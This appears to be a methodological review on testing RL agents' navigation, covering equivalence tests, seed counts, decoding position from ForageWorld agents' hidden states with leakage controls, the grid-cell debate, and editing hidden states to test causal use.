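An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two groups had the same mean. A $p$ above 0.05 does not show that the groups are alike, because the experiment may be too small to detect a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in *Social Psychological and Personality Science* that used the phrase "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe this mistake as still widespread across the sciences.

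Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. They then try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure, which came from comparing generic drugs with the originals, is called two one-sided tests (TOST). If $d$ is the observed difference between two groups of $n$ seeds and $s$ is their standard deviation, the two test statistics are

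$$t_L = \frac{d + \delta}{s\sqrt{2/n}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{d - \delta}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

A large positive $t_L$ is evidence that the true difference is above $-\delta$, and a large negative $t_U$ is evidence that it is below $\delta$. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the groups are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% outside one end.

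Here is an example with invented numbers. Agents with a position loss have a mean score of 10.0 and reward-only agents 9.8, a difference of −0.2. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 in both groups, and the researchers chose a margin of 0.5 in advance.

| Seeds per group (invented data) | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalent within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.79 to 0.39 | p = 0.54 | Not shown |
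| 20 | −0.47 to 0.07 | p = 0.21 | Yes |
| 50 | −0.37 to −0.03 | p = 0.048 | Yes |

The ordinary test finds no significant difference with either 5 or 20 seeds, but only the result with 20 supports a claim of equivalence. With 5, the interval extends 0.59 to each side of the observed difference, so even two identical means would have failed the equivalence test at this standard deviation. With 50, the groups differ significantly but are still equivalent, because the difference is smaller than the margin.

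*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends a stricter criterion, that the 95% interval lie inside the margin. With 20 seeds, that interval runs from −0.52 to 0.12, so the example would narrowly fail.

### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares variants of a language model, 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all 10 were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can therefore often get the result they want.

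A margin is easier to defend if it is based on a difference that people already care about. *Learned but Not Read* (2026), which studies models that predict eye movements, sets its margin at 20% of the gain from a known improvement. For ForageWorld, one could use 20% of the gap in survival time between agents with and without recurrent memory. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. This makes the test feasible, but it gives a small study a wide margin, so a finding of equivalence rules out only large differences.

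It also helps to include an agent that ought to fail. *Equifinality* tested a variant with a different design, and the variant's interval lay entirely below zero, which suggests that the measure could detect a real difference. A memoryless agent could serve the same purpose in ForageWorld.

If "behaviour" covers several measures, each one has to pass its equivalence test. This requirement doesn't raise the risk of falsely claiming equivalence, but it makes true equivalence harder to establish. With ten independent measures and an 80% chance of passing each, two truly identical groups would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. It therefore makes sense to name a few important measures in advance and report the rest regardless of the results.

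### Why the seed is the unit of analysis

Testing one agent on 1,000 episodes shows precisely how that agent behaves, but reveals little about what another training run would have produced. Krishnamachari calls it pseudoreplication when researchers count related observations like these as independent. The usual remedy is to summarise each run in one number and calculate the statistics from those numbers.

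The size of the mistake is easy to work out. With $S$ seeds and $K$ episodes per seed, the standard error of a group's mean is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S K}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 between seeds and 2 between one agent's episodes, and researchers test 5 seeds on 200 episodes each. The standard error is 0.23. If they treat the 1,000 episodes as independent, they calculate a standard error of about 0.07, and their confidence interval is less than a third as wide as it should be. Running more episodes per seed would barely reduce the true standard error, because variation between seeds alone contributes 0.22.

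Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated a similar mistake with image classifiers. When results varied a lot between seeds, intervals that ignored this variation contained the true difference only about 53% of the time instead of 95%, regardless of the number of runs.

The same problem affects the ForageWorld regression, which lets the overall rate of returning differ between its five agents but assumes they all have the same preferences. One could instead fit the model to each agent separately and compare the coefficients across seeds.

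### How many seeds

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, brought power analysis to deep reinforcement learning, so that researchers could choose the number of seeds from the size of the difference they wanted to detect. For equivalence, Knopov and Shvai give the number of runs per group as

$$n \ge \frac{2 s^2\,(z_{0.95} + z_{(1+\pi)/2})^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the desired chance of success if the groups are truly equal, and $z_q$ is the point below which a fraction $q$ of a standard normal distribution lies. In the invented example, an 80% chance requires about 18 seeds per group. Halving the margin raises this to 69. If the true difference is 0.2 instead of zero, the original margin requires about 35. Knopov and Shvai don't trust the formula below five runs and recommend at least that many.

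They applied it to an earlier comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other, but the comparison failed to establish equivalence within 0.01. Given how much the runs varied, two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of establishing it, and an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method.

The recommended number of seeds depends on the purpose. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 and calls 30 comfortable. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of fast benchmark environments, the 95% interval around the final score extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds sometimes gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first runs happened to agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting a gain of 5 percentage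 points takes 16 seeds per group and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds, according to *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking.

Some recent studies use enough seeds for a reasonable test. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) applies TOST to two reinforcement learning agents with 20 seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and starts each variant from the same random state to compare matched runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that paired comparisons can reduce variability and the number of runs needed. Pairing helps only if matched runs have similar results, and in a long training run the effect of a shared starting point may soon fade. Testing all agents in the same arenas is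 an easier way to remove some of the noise.

ForageWorld's performance curves average five seeds, with shading that shows one standard deviation. With five seeds per group, the 90% interval for the difference between two groups extends about 1.2 standard deviations to each side. Even if two curves matched exactly, the groups could therefore still differ by more than the width of the shading on either side of a curve. Twenty seeds per group would narrow the interval to about half a standard deviation on each side, but at one or two days per run, the 40 runs would take 40 to 80 days on one graphics processor.

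### Making the task harder

Agents may behave the same in an easy task only because they don't need to know their position. In a small arena, an agent that gets lost will soon find food again. A claim of unchanged behaviour is more convincing if it also holds in tasks where navigation is difficult.

Larger arenas are the obvious first step, as the ForageWorld result suggests. Researchers should estimate the difference between the loss's effects in large and small arenas, with its own interval, because the two effects might be nearly equal even if only the one in large arenas is significant. If each combination of arena size and loss has its own independent runs, that interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the interval for a single effect, and narrowing it to the same width takes twice as many seeds. Researchers should also distinguish training new agents in a large arena, which tests whether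 the loss helps them learn the larger task, from moving agents there after training in a small one, which tests whether what they learned carries over.

Errors in path integration have more time to build up in longer episodes, so a difference that is invisible after 500 steps may be clear after 5,000. But weaker agents die sooner, so a comparison late in the episode includes only the survivors, which may have had easy arenas. Replaying the same long histories to both groups avoids this problem when comparing action probabilities.

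Removing landmarks tests whether agents find their way by remembering what places look like. In ForageWorld, however, agents have to infer their own movement from shifts in the view, so clearing the arena would disrupt that as well. Researchers could instead rearrange the trees and rocks around a food patch while the agent is away. The agent could still see itself moving, but it could no longer recognise the patch by its surroundings. If reward-only agents then failed to return and agents with a position loss succeeded, the two groups would have behaved similarly before while navigating in different ways.

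Displacing the agents, as in the experiments with carried ants, separates the two methods more directly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared their agents' widening loops with the search path of a displaced ant, but only by appearance, and they did not report displacing the agents. Suppose an agent is heading for a patch 30 cells to the north, and the researchers move it 20 cells east between two steps. An agent that relies on path integration should keep going north and end up about 20 cells east of the patch. An agent that recognises its new surroundings should correct its course to the west. The move has to be longer than the width of the view, so that the agent can't work out the shift from cells it sees both before and after. Because the jump itself might disrupt the network, a control group should see an equally abrupt change of view but end up back in place, for instance by spending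 one step elsewhere and then returning. If reward-only agents missed the patch by the same 20 cells as agents with a position loss, they would probably be keeping track of their movements in some form, even if a linear probe found no position code.

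## Decoding position from the hidden state and checking the result

Moving an agent to an unfamiliar spot can show how it finds its way, but not what its hidden state contains. To test whether the hidden state encodes position, researchers fit a decoder that predicts the agent's position from it. Fitting the decoder takes a few lines of code, and most of the effort goes into ruling out other sources of accuracy, such as elapsed time or the agent's closeness to where it was a few steps earlier.

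### Fitting the decoder

As with the simple probe described earlier, researchers record an agent with frozen weights, here in arenas that are new to it. They then choose a time offset $\Delta$ and look for a linear map from the hidden state $h_t$ to the true position $p_{t+\Delta}$. An offset of 0 tests for the present position, −50 for the position 50 steps earlier and 50 for the position 50 steps later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate map for each offset by ridge regression, which minimises

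$$\sum_t \lVert p_{t+\Delta} - (A_\Delta h_t + b_\Delta)\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A_\Delta \rVert^2$$

The matrix $A_\Delta$ has 2 rows and 512 columns, and $b_\Delta$ has 2 entries, so each offset requires fitting 1,026 numbers. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, the data would barely constrain some weights, because some units stay inactive for entire episodes.

If $H$ and $P$ contain the recorded hidden states and positions, one row per time step and with the averages subtracted, the solution is

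$$A_\Delta = P^\top H\,(H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

Ridge regression with penalty $\alpha$ multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight along each principal direction of the hidden states by $s^2/(s^2+\alpha)$, where $s^2$ is the total squared variation along that direction. The weight halves if $s^2$ equals $\alpha$ and shrinks almost to zero if $s^2$ is much smaller. Ridge regression can therefore miss a position code that consists of small fluctuations. Researchers should choose $\alpha$ on data they don't use for the final test. They should also choose it separately for each agent, because a value that suits agents trained with a position loss might suppress a fainter code in agents trained only on reward.

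The frame needs a precise definition too. In their methods section, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the target as the displacement between the agent's present position and its position $\Delta$ steps away. In the results they describe it as position relative to the start, which is also what the position head learned to predict. They compare this with an "egocentric" target, which in one place they define relative to the body's orientation. A fully egocentric target would be

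$$R(-\theta_t)\,(p_{t+\Delta} - p_t)$$

where $R(-\theta_t)$ rotates the displacement so that the agent's heading $\theta_t$ always points the same way. If the hidden state encodes the next turn as left or right, a decoder for displacement to the north and east could miss it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the last 25%. They measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between decoded and true positions, in cells. The RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing how far the agent ranges from the start. A decoder with an RMSE of 8 cells accounts for 93% of the squared distance from the start if the agent's root-mean-square distance is 30 cells, but only 36% if it is 10 cells. Agents with and without a position loss may range over different distances, so researchers should report this percentage as well as the RMSE.

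The baseline in ForageWorld is the agent's average displacement, which is roughly the error of a decoder that always outputs the starting cell. If the baseline is a plain average of distances, it is slightly harder to beat than that decoder's RMSE. For example, if half the distances are 10 and half are 30, the average is 20 and the RMSE is 22.4. A decoder that beats the baseline must be using some information about where the agent is relative to the start, not just how far away agents usually are. Beating the baseline doesn't show which moment that information concerns.

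### How far ahead the present position reaches

As explained earlier, the present position must account for part of the success in decoding ForageWorld agents' positions 50 to 100 steps ahead. A random walk gives an idea of how much. Suppose a walker takes steps $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of length 1, each in a random direction. Its mean squared distance after $n$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_1 + \dots + u_n \rVert^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_i \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}[u_i \cdot u_j] = n$$

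because the products of different steps average zero. The walker is therefore about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ cells away after 50 steps and 10 cells away after 100. In an arena 96 cells wide, always guessing the centre gives an error of about $96/\sqrt{6} \approx 39$ cells if the walker spends equal time everywhere. The present position alone predicts the position 50 steps ahead with an error of only 7 cells.

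A foraging agent tends to keep going in one direction, which takes it further than a purely random walk would. Suppose the walker repeats its last direction with probability 0.85 and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The average dot product of two steps $k$ apart is then $0.8^k$ instead of zero, and the walker is about 20 cells from its start after 50 steps and 29 after 100. Both distances are still well below 39.

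For the LSTM agents, Berg found that the decoding error stayed below the baseline within about 100 steps of the present and levelled off at around 10 cells beyond that. A random walker is typically about 10 cells from its starting point after 100 steps. The agents don't walk at random, so the match is partly luck, but knowing only the present position could produce a horizon of about 50 to 100 steps. The same reasoning applies to past positions, which weakens the evidence that the agents remember them.

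To isolate planning, the baseline has to include everything about the future that can be predicted from the present. Researchers can predict the future position from the true present position, the last few moves and the current view, then add the hidden state to the predictors and measure how much the error falls on held-out data. Berg ran a simpler test, decoding the displacement from the present position to the future one, and the error mostly stayed near the baseline. Success would still have been ambiguous, because displacement can be partly predicted without planning. An agent at the eastern edge can only go west, so its present position predicts its displacement, and an agent walking north will probably be further north ten steps later.

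Forks in the route allow a more direct test. Within one episode, an agent may leave the same lake several times, with similar levels of food and drink, and go to different patches. If its hidden state at the lake predicts which patch it will visit, its current position can't explain the prediction. Even then, the hidden state might contain a memory that will influence the choice later, such as where the agent last saw cows, rather than a route.

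### Leaks through time

Berg first tried a common decoding method. He randomly assigned 75% of the steps in one episode to training and tested the decoder on the rest. The error was almost zero within 10 steps of the present and still very low 1,000 steps away in either direction, which he considered implausible.

One cause was that hidden states change gradually. Berg compared them across 2,000 steps and found that consecutive states were very similar, while states far apart in time were fairly distinct. Each state therefore roughly indicates when it occurred, so within a single episode a decoder can learn where the agent was at each time even if the hidden states don't encode position.

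The random split made this easier. About 94% of test steps ($1 - 0.25^2$) have at least one of their two neighbours in the training set, and the agent moves at most one cell per step, so a decoder could get within a cell of the correct position by interpolating between neighbours.

Berg then fitted one decoder to many episodes. A timestamp is less useful to such a decoder, because agents are in different places at step 1,000 of different episodes. The error rose as he added episodes. With 30 episodes, it was still well below the baseline at intermediate offsets, but the decoder also did better than chance 1,000 steps away, so some of the leak remained. Finally, he split each episode by time, training on the first 75% and testing on the last 25%, as in the main paper. The error at distant offsets rose to the baseline.

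His use of the 1,000-step offset as a negative control is worth copying, though it isn't infallible. An agent that keeps travelling between the same two patches might really be somewhat predictable 1,000 steps ahead.

Dividing episodes by time can make a position code look worse than it is. ForageWorld agents explore at first and later travel between patches they have found, so the training and test data come from different kinds of movement. Errors in path integration have also had longer to build up by the last quarter. A smaller problem is that if $\Delta$ is 50, the targets for the last 50 training steps fall in the test period. Leaving a gap between the two periods solves this.

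A more serious concern is that every test episode also contributed to the decoder's training. If an agent settles beside a lake in the north-east, its hidden state may keep a trace of that lake, which the decoder can learn to associate with the north-east. Simmons-Edler and colleagues varied the number of arenas to check that the decoder did not depend on such cues, which makes this explanation less likely. But the decoder was still trained on data from the arenas used to test it, even though those arenas were new to the agent. Testing on whole episodes left out of training would rule this explanation out.

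Stages of training are also hard to compare because better agents live longer and supply more data. Berg therefore selected 20 episodes that lasted more than 6,000 steps and used only steps 500 to 5,500. This equalises the amount of data, but such long episodes are unusual early in training, so the selected ones may not be typical of that stage.

### What each control excludes

| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it excludes |
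|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Feed the same observations to a network with random weights and decode from that | Any recurrent network retains traces of its input |
| View and elapsed time | Decode from these instead of the hidden state | Position is evident without memory |
| Shifted targets | Pair hidden states with positions from another time or episode | Two slowly changing signals match by chance |
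| Control task | Decode random labels attached to places | The probe is flexible enough to learn any mapping |
| Whole episodes held out | Test on arenas that played no part in fitting | The decoder learned features of particular arenas |
| Common movement | Send all networks along the same routes | The agents differ only in where they go |

In a task where the view reveals movement, a decoder can recover position accurately even from an untrained network's hidden state. If decoding from a trained agent is no more accurate, there is no evidence that training created the position code.

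Shuffling the positions at random across time steps is a common but weak control. Suppose an agent's position takes about 200 steps to become roughly independent of its earlier value. Twenty episodes of 5,000 steps then contain 100,000 recorded positions but only about 500 independent ones, while the decoder fits 513 numbers for each coordinate. Because real positions change smoothly, a decoder can match them by luck over long stretches. Shuffling removes this smoothness, so the errors for shuffled positions cluster tightly around the baseline and make an unremarkable result look significant. Pairing the hidden states from one episode with the positions from another preserves the smoothness and gives a more realistic range of errors. The probability that the true pairing has a lower error than all of 99 false ones by chance is 1%.

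Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 in research on language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising the labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A control task for position could give each of the arena's 9,216 cells a random label. A linear decoder can't learn such a labelling, so the control matters mainly for nonlinear probes. Low selectivity means that the probe could have succeeded however the hidden state arranged information about position. It doesn't mean that the hidden state lacks this information, because the probe needs it to look up the label.

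The last control matters most when comparing agents with and without a position loss. An agent that wanders further gives the decoder a wider range of positions to learn from and also accumulates more error. Replaying the same recorded observations through both networks, as in the comparison of action probabilities, removes this difference.

### When a linear probe finds nothing

The drop to chance in ForageWorld without the position loss excludes only the kind of code that a weighted sum of the units can recover. Suppose four units encode the east–west coordinate $x$ as

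$$\sin\frac{2\pi x}{12}, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi x}{12}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi x}{13}, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi x}{13}$$

The units with a period of 12 determine $x$ up to multiples of 12, and those with a period of 13 determine it up to multiples of 13. Together they can distinguish every cell in a row of 156, more than the arena's 96, so a nonlinear probe could recover $x$ exactly. A linear probe explains only about 2% of the variance in $x$, because the waves rise and fall about eight times across the arena while $x$ increases steadily.

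The probe might also use the wrong reference frame. A reward-only agent may track its position relative to the last lake it visited, which is more useful for survival than its position relative to the start. Unless the hidden state also contains the lake's position relative to the start, even a nonlinear probe will fail to decode the agent's, although the agent can still find its way back to the water.

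In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The model received the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to remember anything out of view. The researchers trained probes to classify a cell as agent, goal, wall, open ground or padding, using the model's internal activity and the cell's coordinates. A linear probe was right 39.1% of the time, compared with about 70% for a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. They conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

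That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The linear probe adds a score based on the model's activity to a score based on the cell's coordinates, so the cells it assigns to any one class form a convex region. If it labels the cells on both sides of the agent as open, it must label the agent's own cell as open too. It therefore can't draw the correct map, even if the model's activity encodes the agent's coordinates perfectly linearly. A fairer comparison would decode the two coordinates directly with both types of probe, as in ForageWorld.

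A powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Arghal and colleagues considered this when they decoded the model's next ten moves with probes of one, two and four layers. They argue that if the probes were solving the maze, larger ones should consistently do better, but the two-layer probe did best overall. This is some evidence that the probes weren't solving the maze, though the four-layer probe may have overfitted the 3,000 training trajectories.

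Their baseline of random guessing among four moves is easy to beat, much as average displacement is in ForageWorld. On open ground, an agent whose goal lies down and to the right needs only two of the four moves. Guessing between those two gets five moves in a row right about 3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among all four. The best probe got 7.3%, only a little more than twice the rate for guessing between two moves.

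For ForageWorld, Berg considered kernel regression, which can fit curved relationships. He expected it to be more accurate than ridge regression but rejected it as too slow and suggested it for future work. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of time steps, so with 50,000 steps it would need roughly 10,000 times as much as ridge regression. Using 5,000 steps spaced well apart would cut that ratio to about 100 and lose little information, because neighbouring hidden states are similar.

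It would also help to know how weak a position code the linear decoder could have detected. Researchers can test this by adding an artificial position signal to the hidden states of a reward-only agent and weakening it until the decoder fails. If the decoder performs at chance on the original hidden states, any linear code of that kind must be weaker than the weakest signal it could detect.

### Place-like and grid-like units

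Neuroscientists often study spatial codes one cell at a time, and many researchers apply their measures to artificial agents. These measures start from a rate map, which shows a unit's average activity in each part of the arena and makes any place fields visible. Spatial information measures how unevenly the activity is distributed:

$$I = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{r_i}{\bar r}\,\log_2\frac{r_i}{\bar r}$$

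Here $p_i$ is the share of time the agent spends in part $i$, $r_i$ is the unit's average activity there, and $\bar r$ is its overall average. A unit with an activity of 1 in a quarter of the arena and 0 elsewhere scores 2 bits. The formula assumes firing rates, which can't be negative, but the activity of a GRU unit can be. Adding a constant makes the activity positive but changes the score. For example, adding 1 everywhere to the activity of the unit above lowers its score to 0.08 bits, although a linear decoder could use it equally well.

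The grid score tests for the hexagonal pattern of grid cells. It compares the rate map's autocorrelation, which shows how well the map matches shifted copies of itself, with rotated versions of it. A hexagonal pattern's autocorrelation matches itself after a rotation of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150, and the score is the difference between how well it matches at the first two angles and at the other three.

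A unit's weight in a decoder cannot replace such measures. Berg defined a unit's contribution as the size of its weight times the standard deviation of its activity. Suppose one unit's activity is $x + n$, where $x$ is position and $n$ is an unrelated fluctuation, and another's is $n$ alone. The best decoder subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's, so both units get weights of equal size, even though the second contains no information about position.

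Luo, Mok and Love argue in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* that spatially tuned units are a poor sign of spatial processing. They passed images of a virtual room through networks already trained to recognise objects. Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, border cells or head-direction cells (which respond to the direction the animal faces), and a linear decoder could recover the viewer's location. Decoding also worked with untrained networks. Removing the units with the strongest spatial tuning and refitting the decoder made little difference to decoding.

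The paper's reviewers at *eLife* were not convinced that this applies to brains. One objected that most of the tuned units also depended on the direction of view, which suggests they were responding to particular sights. Another pointed out that such cells persist in rodents in the dark. The reviewers also noted that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising, and that a proper test would remove units from a network that actually navigates. Luo, Mok and Love replied that they were offering a null model for testing claims about cell types, not a model of the brain.

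This reply seems right for research on agents, because a count of place-like units is hard to interpret without the count from an untrained network. But the experiment used a single room with distinctive walls, where one image can be enough to identify a location. The result is therefore most relevant to agents trained in a fixed layout, and less relevant to ForageWorld, where a view of an unfamiliar arena is rarely enough to locate the agent.

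Grid cells have caused a longer dispute. Several groups reported that networks trained to path-integrate develop grid-like units, and concluded that path integration explains why brains have them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated box 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to track it with an error below 10 cm, but few had even one unit with a high grid score. Some high-scoring units had a triangular shape with no repeating pattern.

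Whether grid-like units appeared depended on the training target. They appeared when the networks had to output bumps of activity centred on different places, each surrounded by an inhibitory ring of a particular shape. They did not appear when the targets were Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates or bumps without the ring. The programmer's choice of bump width determined the grid spacing. The position loss in ForageWorld uses Cartesian coordinates, so a lack of grid-like units there would not be evidence against path integration.

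Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grid cells emerge exactly when earlier theory predicts they should. In that theory, set out in their paper *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, hexagonal patterns depend on activity that can't be negative as well as on path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues had already tested settings where the theory predicts grids, and most of those networks did not develop them. Only one run in a dense sweep of 1,086 had better grid scores than networks with the most favourable target. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintain in a follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it separately.

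Neither side's results suggest that training a network to path-integrate is sufficient to produce grid cells. They still disagree, largely about whether the extra conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or build the expected result into the model. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, separate what grid cells compute from why their code takes an odd form. They consider the link with path integration well supported, partly because disrupting grid cells impairs animals' performance. Grid cells may therefore serve path integration even though a network can path-integrate without them.

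In some networks, the types of unit clearly matter. Redman, Acosta and colleagues found in *Not so griddy* (2024) that removing the units with the highest grid, border or band scores from path-integrating networks increased position error more than removing random units did. (Band cells are active in parallel stripes.) The same removals had less effect in networks that had to track two agents at once. In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* (2025), Chu, Wu and colleagues traced a pathway in which band cells receive velocity information, band and grid cells integrate it together, and grid cells output the location.

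These findings are compatible with those from the object-recognition networks because the tests differ. Luo, Mok and Love refitted their decoder after removing units, which tests whether the remaining units contain the same information. Redman and colleagues left the network's output layer unchanged, which tests which units the trained network relies on. A network can rely on certain units even if a new decoder could decode position without them.

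Grid-like units made little difference in ForageWorld. Berg connected the LSTM to hand-built modules whose activity shifts as the agent moves, which can produce grid-like patterns. Neither the agents' performance nor the decoding of position improved measurably. When the network could freely adjust how fast the activity shifted, the speeds became so high that the modules lost their spatial pattern. With tighter constraints, some modules kept a pattern that could have been informative, and one LSTM unit's activity had a correlation of 0.53 with that of a module unit. But the LSTM units that correlated with the modules were not the ones that contributed most to decoding position.

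Berg assumed that 8,002 consecutive time steps were independent, and so counted any correlation above 0.022 as significant. If only one step in 100 were effectively independent, the threshold would be about 0.22. The correlation of 0.53 would still exceed it, but many weaker ones would not.

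## Testing whether the policy uses the decoded position

A probe can recover an agent's position even if the policy uses only other directions in the hidden state. To test whether the policy uses the decoded position, researchers edit the hidden state of a trained agent as it acts and compare its actions with those of an unedited copy. They can remove the decoded position, shift it, or swap in the value from another location. If the policy uses it, removing it should make the agent navigate worse, while shifting it should cause errors in a particular direction. Swapping tests the same prediction with values that the network produced.

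One formula covers all three edits. If a linear probe outputs $\hat p = Ah + b$, the smallest change to the hidden state that makes it output a chosen position $p^*$ is

$$h' = h + A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1}(p^* - \hat p)$$

Researchers remove the decoded position by setting $p^*$ to the same place at every step. They shift it 20 cells east by setting $p^*$ to $\hat p + (20, 0)$, and swap it by setting $p^*$ to the position decoded from a hidden state recorded somewhere else.

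### Removing the decoded position

If an agent relies on the position code, it should have trouble reaching places it can't see once the code is removed, especially in a large arena. It should still walk normally to food it can see.

Worse performance after editing the decoded position is weak evidence that the policy uses it, because almost any large edit disrupts a network. The usual control is to edit the hidden state along perhaps 50 random directions, moving it equally far each time. Just deleting a random direction may be too small an edit, because it would remove only about 0.2% of the variance of a 512-unit hidden state on average, and the decoded directions may contain much more.

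A random edit of the same size as the position edit is a lenient control, because most of it falls in directions that don't affect the policy's output. A stricter control would add the difference between two real hidden states with the same decoded position, rescaled to that size. The network's hidden states vary in that direction, but the edit doesn't change the decoded position.

Removal can also miss a code that the policy uses, because the network may store position more than once. Suppose two units both carry the agent's distance east of its start, one with a random error of 1 cell and the other with an error of 3 cells. The best linear probe weights them 9 to 1 and is off by about 0.95 cells. Removing the direction this probe reads leaves almost no position signal in the first unit but 88% of it in the second. A new probe could still recover the distance to within about 3.4 cells, close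 enough to bring a food patch into view.

Researchers should therefore fit a new probe to the edited states, remove the position information it decodes, and repeat until no probe beats chance. Each round also removes more information about anything that correlates with position, such as elapsed time, so they have to make the random edits larger to match.

### Shifting the decoded position

Suppose an agent is 30 cells east of its start and heading back when researchers edit its spatial representation to shift the decoded position 20 cells north. If the policy uses this representation to navigate, the agent should head south-west instead of west and end up about 20 cells south of the start. A random edit might disrupt the agent's navigation, but it is unlikely to produce an error of that size in that direction.

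Many studies test only whether the output changes. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes explained 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position in IRIS and 81% in DIAMOND. Probes on raw pixels and on a network with random weights did worse than always guessing the average. Zhang then shifted IRIS's hidden states along the probes' weights. Larger shifts changed its predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concluded that the network uses these representations.

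This doesn't follow, because larger shifts in random directions would presumably also change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no such control. The KL divergence also measures only how much a prediction changed, not whether the ball in it moved further to the right. Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle than on the ball, because shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect. But the shifts were matched by their length in the hidden state, so they may not have moved the decoded paddle and ball equally far.

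The probe's weights can also be the wrong direction in which to shift the activity. Take the earlier pair of units with activities $x + n$ and $n$, where $x$ is position and the best probe subtracts the second unit from the first. To raise the decoded position by 20, the formula above adds 10 to the first unit and subtracts 10 from the second, whereas a real change in position would affect only the first. The edit would therefore change the actions of a policy that depends only on the second unit, even though that policy doesn't use position.

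Researchers can avoid this by fitting a model in the opposite direction, which predicts the hidden state from position:

$$h \approx Bp + c, \qquad h' = h + Bd$$

Here $d$ is the desired shift. In the example, this adds 20 to the first unit and leaves the second unchanged. The model should also include variables that tend to change with position, such as hunger, or $B$ will partly reflect them.

A shift can also produce hidden states that never occur when the network runs normally. If an edit pushes a GRU unit to 1.5, outside its normal range, we could learn nothing about normal behaviour from the effects. The shifted position should at least lie inside the arena, and the edited state should be no further from the recorded states than the recorded states typically are from each other.

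### Swapping in a state from another location

With a swap, each value comes from a state the network reached, though the combination may still be new. If the agent receives the position component of a state recorded west of its start, it should head east to get back. Swapping the whole hidden state is stronger but less specific, because it also replaces the agent's memory of food, predators and everything else. The two swaps are most informative together, because the whole swap shows whether the method can change the action at all, and the partial swap shows how much of that effect comes from the position code.

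Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, made this comparison in three models that steer a robot after a moving person, using video and a text description of the person. In some tests, a simulated bump turned the robot until the person was out of view. Linear probes on the models' internal activity at the moment of decision could read which way the robot had turned, although in one model this information came through the model's own planned turn. The information would have been useful, since a scripted controller that knew the direction found the person again significantly more often with every model.

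The researchers rendered each rotation a second time in mirror image, keeping all earlier video frames identical. They then copied parts of the internal activity from the mirrored run into the original and calculated

$$M = \frac{\sum_e \operatorname{sign}(D_e)\,\Delta_e}{\sum_e |D_e|}$$

where $D_e$ is how much mirroring changed the robot's next turn in event $e$, and $\Delta_e$ is how much the copied part changed it. If mirroring changes a turn by 10 degrees and the copied part changes it by 8 in the same direction, the share is 80%.

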